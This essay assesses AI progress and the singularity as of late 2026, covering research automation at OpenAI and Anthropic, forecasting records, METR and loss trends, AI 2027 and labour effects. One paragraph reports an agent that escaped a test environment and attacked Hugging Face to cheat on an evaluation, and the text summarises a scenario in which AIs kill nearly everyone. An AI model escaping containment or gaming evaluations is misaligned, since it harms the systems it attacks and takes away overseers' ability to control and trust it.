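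Training time is a separate limit on how fast AI can improve, because a large training run can take three months or more, however clever the people or machines that planned it. Companies can improve a model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient training would shorten the run, but it is unclear how far either method can go. Training data could also run short, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain the current pace beyond 2028. Models can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but checking an answer in biology may require an experiment.

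Institutions can also slow the feedback loop. In Luuk's simulation, a highly intelligent artificial researcher finished digital work 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten steps required slow outside authorization, the advantage fell to 2.8 times, because greater intelligence did not shorten the wait for approval. This result assumes that the researcher cannot persuade or bypass the authorities.

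Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible and consistent with the evidence. In September 2026 they judged that automation had not yet reached the threshold for one but was probably approaching it. They argue for preparing now more because of the stakes than because of a precise probability, since laws and safeguards can take years to set up. The detection results strengthen this argument, because governments that waited for proof of acceleration might have only weeks left to act.

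They also accept that even machines with superhuman abilities might not greatly speed up other technology, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Max More made a similar objection in 1998. A company's software could therefore improve a thousandfold before its customers' homes, hospitals and trains changed much.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

By 2026 the feedback was large enough to measure. Anthropic reported that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, compared with a few per cent in January 2025. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

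OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, estimates success rates for the company's coding agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table's figures for technical questions and training environments come from a Russian news article on the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

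| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds rates for broader categories of work, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The bottleneck argument predicts this unevenness. As agents take over the easier tasks, the harder ones take up more of researchers' time and increasingly determine how fast research proceeds.

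OpenAI's staff are also using agents far more. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents worked 3.1 hours for every hour of human work in the company's September figures, up from less than one hour in June. By October the typical researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from $1,500 in September.

These figures do not show how much faster research has become. The success rates cover the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and OpenAI warns that this selection may have changed during the year. Even if agents did 46% of all the work instantly, people would still have to do the other 54%, so research would go less than twice as fast. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company had also obtained more computing power. An hour of agent time may also produce much more or much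 less than an hour of a person's work.

The figures also do not measure r. Li and colleagues point out that those in OpenAI's September report are not estimates of effective research labour or of the returns to it. Even a real increase in the pace of research would not show whether r is above 1, because automation could bring a burst of fast progress with r below 1 before ideas became too hard to find. To estimate r, economists would need to know how much each company spends on people, on experiments and on running AI researchers, and how much better its software becomes as a result.

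Most of the central ideas still came from people. Researchers working on safety and the later stages of training said people had come up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although AI helped carry them out. Some researchers on the main stage of training said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones. Another believed their own judgment about which ideas deserved attention was still better than Codex's, but was not at all sure this would last.

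Ramez Naam, who had proposed the "event fog" in 1997, gives the sceptical reading in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's tests implied. His warning about those tests is sound, because tests that a computer can mark favour tidy tasks. But if researchers responded to better agents by giving them messier work, the success rates would understate how much the agents had improved.

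OpenAI also tracks results, using its own version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests of ability. On this index, OpenAI's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch estimates 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, a far smaller difference than the growth in agent work, but the two figures cover different models and periods. A steady rise in the index could also correspond to accelerating improvement on another measure, as with chess ratings.

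## 2022 to 2026: how well forecasters foresaw AI progress

If rapid AI progress were completely unpredictable, careful forecasters would do no better than chance. Since 2022, several groups have published AI forecasts precise enough to score. The forecasts cover broad measures, such as an average over many tests, as well as particular achievements, the dates of milestones and effects on society. Forecasters have predicted some of these much better than others.

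### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 forecasters. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers when the institute first scored the forecasts. The table shows the probabilities that the experts and the superforecasters gave to four AI results that later occurred, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

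| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results were not independent, because all of them depended on how fast language models improved. A forecaster who was wrong about that would probably miss all four, so the table is evidence of one large mistake more than of four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'.

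The gold medal surprised nearly everyone, but it was clearly conceivable, because the organizers had thought of it three years earlier and the forecasters had given it a probability.

Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

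Individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to their estimates of the risk of human extinction, so the scores do not show whose view of the distant future to trust.

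In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts against the next burst of progress, looking back over eighteen months, and found a similar ranking. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and experts somewhat less, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took "in six months" from a company leader to mean "in six to eighteen months" would have done well. People who always predict fast progress will look good whenever progress is fast, so this result does not show that company leaders have better judgment.

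Forecasts of events in the AI industry have a mixed record. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. A 48% hit rate could be excellent for bold predictions or poor for safe ones, so readers can't judge it without a probability for each forecast.

### Dates for human-level AI

Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked people who publish at the main AI conferences when machines will match humans. They ask when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers and, separately, when machines will be able to take over every occupation completely. The table gives the years by which the combined answers put the chance of each at 50%.

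| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI to be able to do every task barely changed over six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. Such a large revision can be a reasonable response to surprising news, but it means the earlier forecast poorly predicted even what the same profession would think a year later.

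The gap between the columns is a more serious problem. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply could take over every occupation. Yet in 2023, researchers put the second event 69 years after the first. Their forecasts cannot be precise if the wording of the question moves the date by more than half a century.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel that uses a stricter definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that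 happens, the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Combining an 80% chance of AGI this century with a 50% chance that, if it comes this century, it comes by 2050 gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Experts also put a 25% chance on AGI before 2039 and 25% on AGI after 2065, again assuming it comes this century. It is too early to score these forecasts, but their range is wide enough to be compatible with both a singularity in 2045 and none this century.

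AI progress nearly overtook some of the panel's short-range forecasts before the survey closed. METR measures the length of tasks that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

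The panel also forecast when AI would reach eight-hour tasks, with medians of 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take less than ten months at METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports a faster pace of about 3.5 months per doubling, which would shorten that to about five months. Both groups therefore expected either a sharp slowdown or a long delay before a test confirmed the result.

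### Extending the line

Extrapolating trends requires no theory of how AI works, and Vinge warned against trusting it. Recent forecasts made this way have been good when the pace of progress held steady, but poor when it changed during the forecast period.

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising by 14 points a year in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without such reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The table uses Epoch's scores to compare two simple forecasts with what happened. One starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading model of June 2024, and assumes a rise of 6 points a year. The other is a line through the scores of o1-mini (September 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), which rises by nearly 15 points a year.

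| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from mid-2024 | 141.8 | 144.3 |
| Forecast from mid-2025 | 162.4 | 168.6 |
| Actual record | 162.5 | 174 |

The later forecast is almost exactly right for June 2026, though partly by luck. A line that starts at o1, released in December 2024, gives 159.6 instead. The earlier forecast is about 21 points too low in June because the pace more than doubled just after the forecast begins. These forecasts are reconstructions, since Epoch launched the index in late 2025 and scored the older models afterwards.

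Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record of 174, which also appears on Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data. That score was about five points above the later forecast, or four months ahead of it. One high score does not prove that the pace changed again, but METR also examined Anthropic's unreleased models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

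That surprised specialists too. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The cause is still in dispute. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If each company sped up once, Anthropic may have been late to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so a speedup of that size can happen without them. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from two doublings to a third, but it does not rule out METR's explanation, because the two companies could have sped up for different reasons.

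The choice of test also affects whether progress appears to have accelerated. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration around 2024 in four measures and found it in three. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, fitted a single straight line. In that test, models had only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not emphasized.

Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told The Star in *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) that the group had not expected its chart to show such a clear and straight trend. But in *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects, as Naam does, that the tasks are too tidy, since none requires working with or against other agents and mistakes have consequences in few of them. He also thinks the sample of people used to measure human completion times was too small and too biased. A forecaster can therefore predict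 the trend correctly and still misjudge how useful the models will be at work.

### A seven-fold change in loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published pretraining loss, a measure that companies usually keep private. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 0.91 means a typical probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

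In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and less than one year at the new rate.

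Standard scaling laws suggested the opposite, a slowdown. These laws are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, and a simple version is

L = E + aC^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the effective amount of computing, and a and α are constants. E is the part of the text that no model could predict. If C grows at a steady percentage rate g, the loss falls at the rate αg(L − E). As L approaches E, the bracket shrinks and progress slows. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, αg must rise at least sevenfold, through a much faster increase in computing, much better algorithms or both.

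In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and in smaller part to automation. Ord suspects that part of the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect comparisons between those models. There is also less than a year of data on the new pace.

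Loss would have been a poor guide to the acceleration of 2024. It changed little between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, while Epoch's index rose by about 27 points. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect later training.

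Even with a perfect forecast of loss, forecasters would not know what a model could do. OpenAI's models could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of 0.99 and reason usefully in steps at 0.91, and at about 0.76 they began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those values. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. At the recent pace, a company would reach that range about five months after reaching 0.76, so it might know roughly when to expect the new capabilities.

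Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This was partly because the test text and most of the scores were private, so nobody outside the company could have tried. But Pachocki, who had access to both, reports that he did not know which abilities to expect at which loss either.

### A scenario for 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional AI company. The company automates programming early in 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The story also covers espionage, budgets, politics and public opinion. It has two endings, one in which the AIs kill nearly everyone and another in which a small group of people keeps control of them.

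*AI 2027* gives a dated sequence of events for the months after the first superhuman mind, a period Vinge could describe only by analogy. Once machines surpass people, it focuses on who holds power and what happens to humanity. It gives little detail about what the machines discover or how they think, which was much harder to imagine.

Kokotajlo had written a similar story in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described the next five years of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the publication date could take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years up to 2025. That judgment is not independent, since Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped write *AI 2027*.

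The later story, AI 2027, has been tested more systematically. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. In February they estimated that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July put the figure at about 75%. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. One of the worst misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where the scenario predicted a top score of 85% by mid-2025 and the actual top score was about 75%.

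Forecasters who grade their own predictions may be generous, especially with qualitative ones, but Lifland and Kokotajlo published every numerical prediction with its result. The scale is also fair because it separates errors about speed from errors about direction. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, also allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, and put the step between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

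Those dates also changed. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s. After METR's report on Anthropic, the project moved its dates earlier again, as Zvi recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In his reading, AI was already speeding up AI research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

Naam comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. He calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that the original scenario overstates these lengths by more than a hundredfold. The scenario's figures are for tidier tasks, and its authors had warned that real work might be harder. Still, closing a hundredfold gap would take nearly seven doublings, or about two years even at one doubling every 3.5 months.

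Both verdicts could be right. In the scenario, AI research speeds up because agents can do very long tasks on their own. If METR's estimate holds, research at Anthropic sped up while agents at comparable companies were reliable only on short tasks, and people divided up the work and checked it. In that case, the scenario was roughly right about the speedup but partly wrong about its cause.

### What bond markets imply

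Investors also make forecasts, with money at stake. In January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied to AI Hanson's point that a general belief in explosive growth would raise interest rates. They added that people who expect to be dead also have less reason to save, so fear of extinction should raise the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) too:

r = δ + m + γg

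Here δ is the discount rate (Hanson's p), g is again the growth of consumption per head, m is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With δ at 1%, γ at 1 and no risk of extinction, even 2% growth gives a real interest rate of 3%, but thirty-year real rates in the United States were then only about 1.5%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether good or bad, within about thirty years.

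The argument is strong against the idea that investors were nearly certain of a singularity, but much weaker against the idea that they thought it possible. A government bond is valuable mainly in ordinary futures, because an extra dollar matters little to someone who is enormously rich or dead. If investors give a probability q to a singularity that makes them enormously rich or kills them before the bond matures in T years, the bond's price falls by the fraction q, and its yearly yield rises by about −ln(1 − q)/T.

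| Chance of explosive growth or extinction before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A 20% chance within thirty years thus adds only 0.7 percentage points to interest rates, which ordinary changes in government borrowing or monetary policy could hide. Likewise, a rise in rates would not necessarily show that investors expected a singularity, because companies borrowing to build data centres could also cause it.

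The equation also treats everyone as one average person. A worker who expects AI to raise output but destroy wages has a reason to save more, which lowers interest rates. And the few investors who firmly expect explosive growth may not be able to move a market worth trillions, because holding a bet against long-term bonds is expensive.

In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely. But the simple theory may leave out something important, such as the fear of losing wages. Even if the first interpretation is right, the yields show only what investors believed, and many well-informed people underestimated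 AI in those years.

### Effects on society

Almost no forecasts of AI's social effects can be scored yet. The tournament's questions about employment and the software industry's share of the American economy run until 2030. The institute asked its newer panel about AI's impact by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10.

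The top level matches Vinge's comparison for the singularity. Experts therefore thought a change of that size was unlikely within fourteen years, but gave it at least a 10% chance. Their average rating had risen by 0.2 levels in nine months, while that of the superforecasters, who had underestimated AI most in the tournament, had risen by 0.4.

The record so far supports a limited version of the claim that AI progress is unpredictable. Forecasters expected continued improvement, and simple trends predicted its size fairly well while the pace stayed steady. Forecasters did not foresee when the pace would change, gave low probabilities to achievements that soon followed, and could not predict which new abilities would appear at a given training loss. In every scored case, though, someone had already listed the result as a possibility. Scored forecasts cannot measure how often something happens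 that nobody thought to ask about.

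## 2025 and 2026: whether life has become inconceivable

If the strong singularity claim were right, changes that nobody had thought of would have transformed human life by about 2025. In 2025 and 2026, the heads of several AI companies announced that the singularity had begun. But they described a change they had expected for years, and most of them also forecast what would come next.

### The announcements

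On 23 February 2025 Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, posted, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." According to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'*, he used "singularity" to mean the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. So he was claiming that superintelligence was near.

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His claim is mainly about speed, and he describes a soft, or gradual, takeoff. Researchers were already using AI to speed up AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process by which AI systems build better successors. He expected people to get used to each advance, so that "wonders become routine", and to still love their families, play games and swim in lakes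 in the 2030s. He found it hard to imagine what they would have discovered by 2035, but he suggested a few possibilities, including the start of space colonization.

Vinge had also used the event horizon as an image, but he meant that we cannot see past it, whereas Musk and Altman mostly mean that we cannot go back. In January 2026 Musk called the singularity "a point of no return", as LaPresse (2026) reported. A change can be irreversible and still foreseeable. Altman also compares progress to "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, so no point on it could be a horizon.

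Musk's statements about the singularity in 2026 varied. He declared that "2026 is the year of the Singularity" (Electrek, 2026). At the end of January, after AI agents had begun posting on Moltbook, a social network for them, he wrote, "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Ma, 2026). He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people would find themselves in the singularity and still have "a long way to go".

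In *Elon Musk* (2026), a March episode of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, the host asked Musk whether democracy could keep up. Musk answered that "it's called the singularity for a reason", because it is hard to predict what happens in it. Minutes earlier, he had forecast that the economy would be ten times larger in ten years, barring something like a world war, which would require growth of about 26% a year. He called this "a fairly comfortable prediction". He also put the chance of a great future at about 80%. Since he could forecast growth and give odds, the future he described is at most unpredictable, not inconceivable.

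In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Days later, a podcast published an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The analyst Brian Jackson, interviewed for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), disagreed, pointing out that people had set the agent's task and that OpenAI could still shut it down. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that if the transformation is gradual, people can treat every new ability as another sign of it. That makes Altman's gradual version of the singularity hard to test.

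In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested the announcements against several definitions of the singularity. He found no age of abundance, no merging of people with machines and no loss of the ability to look ahead. People could still switch the systems off, he wrote, and greed was the main reason they did not. To test Good's definition, a machine far more capable than any person, he took ten tasks from an earlier bet about human-level AI and judged that current systems could do at most two. He made that count before the autumn's mathematical results, but those results would not change his verdict on the other definitions.

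### Forecasts and outcomes

The table compares dated forecasts with the situation in December 2026. Moravec's forecast comes from The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, and Musk's forecast for 2025 comes from Electrek. The archive lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so it cannot show how often forecasters were right.

| Forecast | Date given | Status |
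|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | by the end of 2000 | missed |
| Moravec: computers with humanlike abilities | around 2010 | missed |
| Kurzweil: $1,000 buys one brain's computation | about 2023 | late on his own newer figures |
| Musk: human-level AI | 2025 | missed |
| Altman: systems that can "figure out novel insights" | 2026 | met, in mathematics |
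| Musk: AI smarter than any human | end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | open |
| Altman: robots that do tasks in the real world | 2027 | open |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | open |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | open |
| Kurzweil: the singularity | about 2045 | open |

Musk made the forecast for 2026 or 2027 at Davos in January, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026). Altman was cautious, writing that 2026 would "likely" bring new insights and 2027 "may" bring the robots.

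Kurzweil's prediction of a $1,000 computer as fast as the human brain is late. Computing per dollar has grown more slowly than his formula implied, which moves the date to about 2029. This conclusion depends on his estimate of the brain's speed, and he would have been right if the brain needed only a twentieth of the computation he assumed. The delay has mattered little to AI because companies train their models on equipment that costs billions of dollars.

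The period Vinge predicted has four years left, and it may be hard to say whether the event has happened. In 2026 AI systems can prove theorems that generations of mathematicians could not, but people still outperform them at much open-ended work. Vinge never specified how many abilities a machine must have before it counts as more intelligent than a person.

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out much clearer terms for Kurzweil's bet with Kapor. In each trial, three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, spending two hours with each, for a total of 24 hours. A session has at least three trials. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. The final session is due in 2029, though Kurzweil may call earlier ones if he raises the money.

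The bet, with $20,000 at stake, is still open. In October 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, in response to a question posed by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reported that two language models had convinced people they were human, but under different rules from the bet's. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds disagreement about whether language models have passed any proper Turing test, and whether passing one is a sign of intelligence. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil had already expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine really passed.

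The result will provide little evidence for or against superintelligence. A computer that answered a hard algebra question within a second would be recognized as a machine, so it has to hide whatever it does better than people. A machine far more capable than any judge could still lose because it was poor at imitating a person.

### Vinge's warning signs

In his 1998 replies, Vinge named three developments that would suggest the singularity was coming. One was a shift to less predictable, biological methods of building very large systems. He expected people to accept some "animal unpredictability" even where lives were at stake, as they had with working dogs, because these methods would be more reliable than conventional engineering in systems of that size.

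This has largely happened in AI. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, describes today's models as having billions or trillions of parameters whose individual contributions are mostly impossible to interpret. But deterministic software is still in use. Much of what AI systems produce is ordinary program code, and mathematicians who want to be certain of an AI's proof have a conventional program check each step. Vinge called his idea more errant than usual, and it concerns how engineers build systems, not how intelligent the systems are.

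Another of his signs was "true, persistent technological unemployment", rather than jobs moving to new sectors. Employment studies do not show it so far. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement in the United States, but found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so part of Canada's decline probably has other causes.

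Call centres come closest to Vinge's description. In October 2026 the data firm Revelio Labs reported that their worldwide employment had grown for more than a decade to a peak in December 2023 and was now 5.3% below it. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The lower pay is a loss for those workers, but Vinge's description excludes this kind of movement between jobs. Marcus also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that large employers were planning to add staff again, some after layoffs. Lasting unemployment might begin with young people failing to find a first job, so the American figures are worth watching.

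Vinge's remaining sign was that the most effective research organizations would no longer suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. The evidence for this conflicts. OpenAI's mathematical model attempted about 4,000 problems in 2026, mostly with a single prompt each, and no mathematics department has the staff to do that. But people still choose the research goals, validate the results and run the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

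AI companies also still compete for particular people. OpenAI recruited Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, to lead its work on recursive self-improvement. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with several top researchers to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine-learning research. These companies are evidently still short of people who can direct research, though their shortage of people to carry it out may be ending.

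### The present in December 2026

AI has changed mathematics more than any other science. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, by *Retraction Watch*'s count. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that dates from 1859.

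Klainerman doubts that such results show an ability to invent new concepts. He compares two nineteenth-century mathematicians, Niels Abel and Évariste Galois. Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois then explained why, through the symmetries of the solutions, and his idea transformed algebra, while hardly anyone remembers Abel's proof. On this view, AI has so far resembled Abel. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. His distinction is useful, but few human mathematicians have matched Galois either, and AI may yet invent a great theory.

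He also compares self-improving AI with the attempt to make a living cell from simple chemicals. Chemists have made many of the parts but cannot get them to sustain one another. The comparison is fair in that no AI system yet improves itself without people. It is weaker as a forecast, because AI systems already help develop their successors, while chemists have no partly working cell to build on.

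Software has changed almost as much, at least at companies such as Anthropic, where AI systems now write most of the code. Economic growth has changed far less. The world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year in the mid-2020s. At that rate, it would take about 78 years to become ten times larger, while Musk expects this to take ten years.

More than a billion people use AI, but an ordinary day would still be familiar to their parents. Most people still travel to work, cook, look after children and see friends, and they wait for a doctor when they fall ill. Altman noted in June 2025 that robots were not yet walking the streets, and that remains broadly true. Axios attributes the delay to the time companies need to redesign their work, governments to acquire expertise and workers to decide when to trust the new systems. In 1998 Vinge expected technology to spread so unevenly that its equivalent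 of the third world might vary "city block by city block". For example, a programmer who supervises AI agents may now live next door to a nurse whose shifts have hardly changed.

### A reader from 1993

An informed reader in 1993, when Vinge's paper appeared, could have understood nearly all of this. Computers had helped prove a famous theorem about colouring maps in 1976, so a machine that solved a harder problem would have been astonishing but understandable. Moltbook would need only a short explanation, since it resembles an internet discussion group of that time, except that its members are programs. One program complained about its human, and another claimed to have a sister.

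TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* recounts an interview in which Kurzweil asked what people would do in 2050, given the intellectual power computers were likely to have. He said that nearly everything could be digitized, including the genetic code. He also complained that people stop calling a branch of AI "AI" once it succeeds, which is close to Altman's remark about wonders becoming routine.

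How engineers built these systems would have been harder to foresee, because abilities in programming and mathematics emerged from training on text without anybody writing them in. But the hardest thing to imagine was probably that people's lives would stay so ordinary alongside such powerful machines. In Vinge's paper, the human era ends soon after superhuman intelligence arrives. A reader who heard that AI had settled the Riemann hypothesis would have expected a transformed world, and might have doubted the news on learning that most people still went to work.

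Even that combination was conceivable. In 1998, within five years of Vinge's paper, Max More argued that slow institutions would delay very capable machines.

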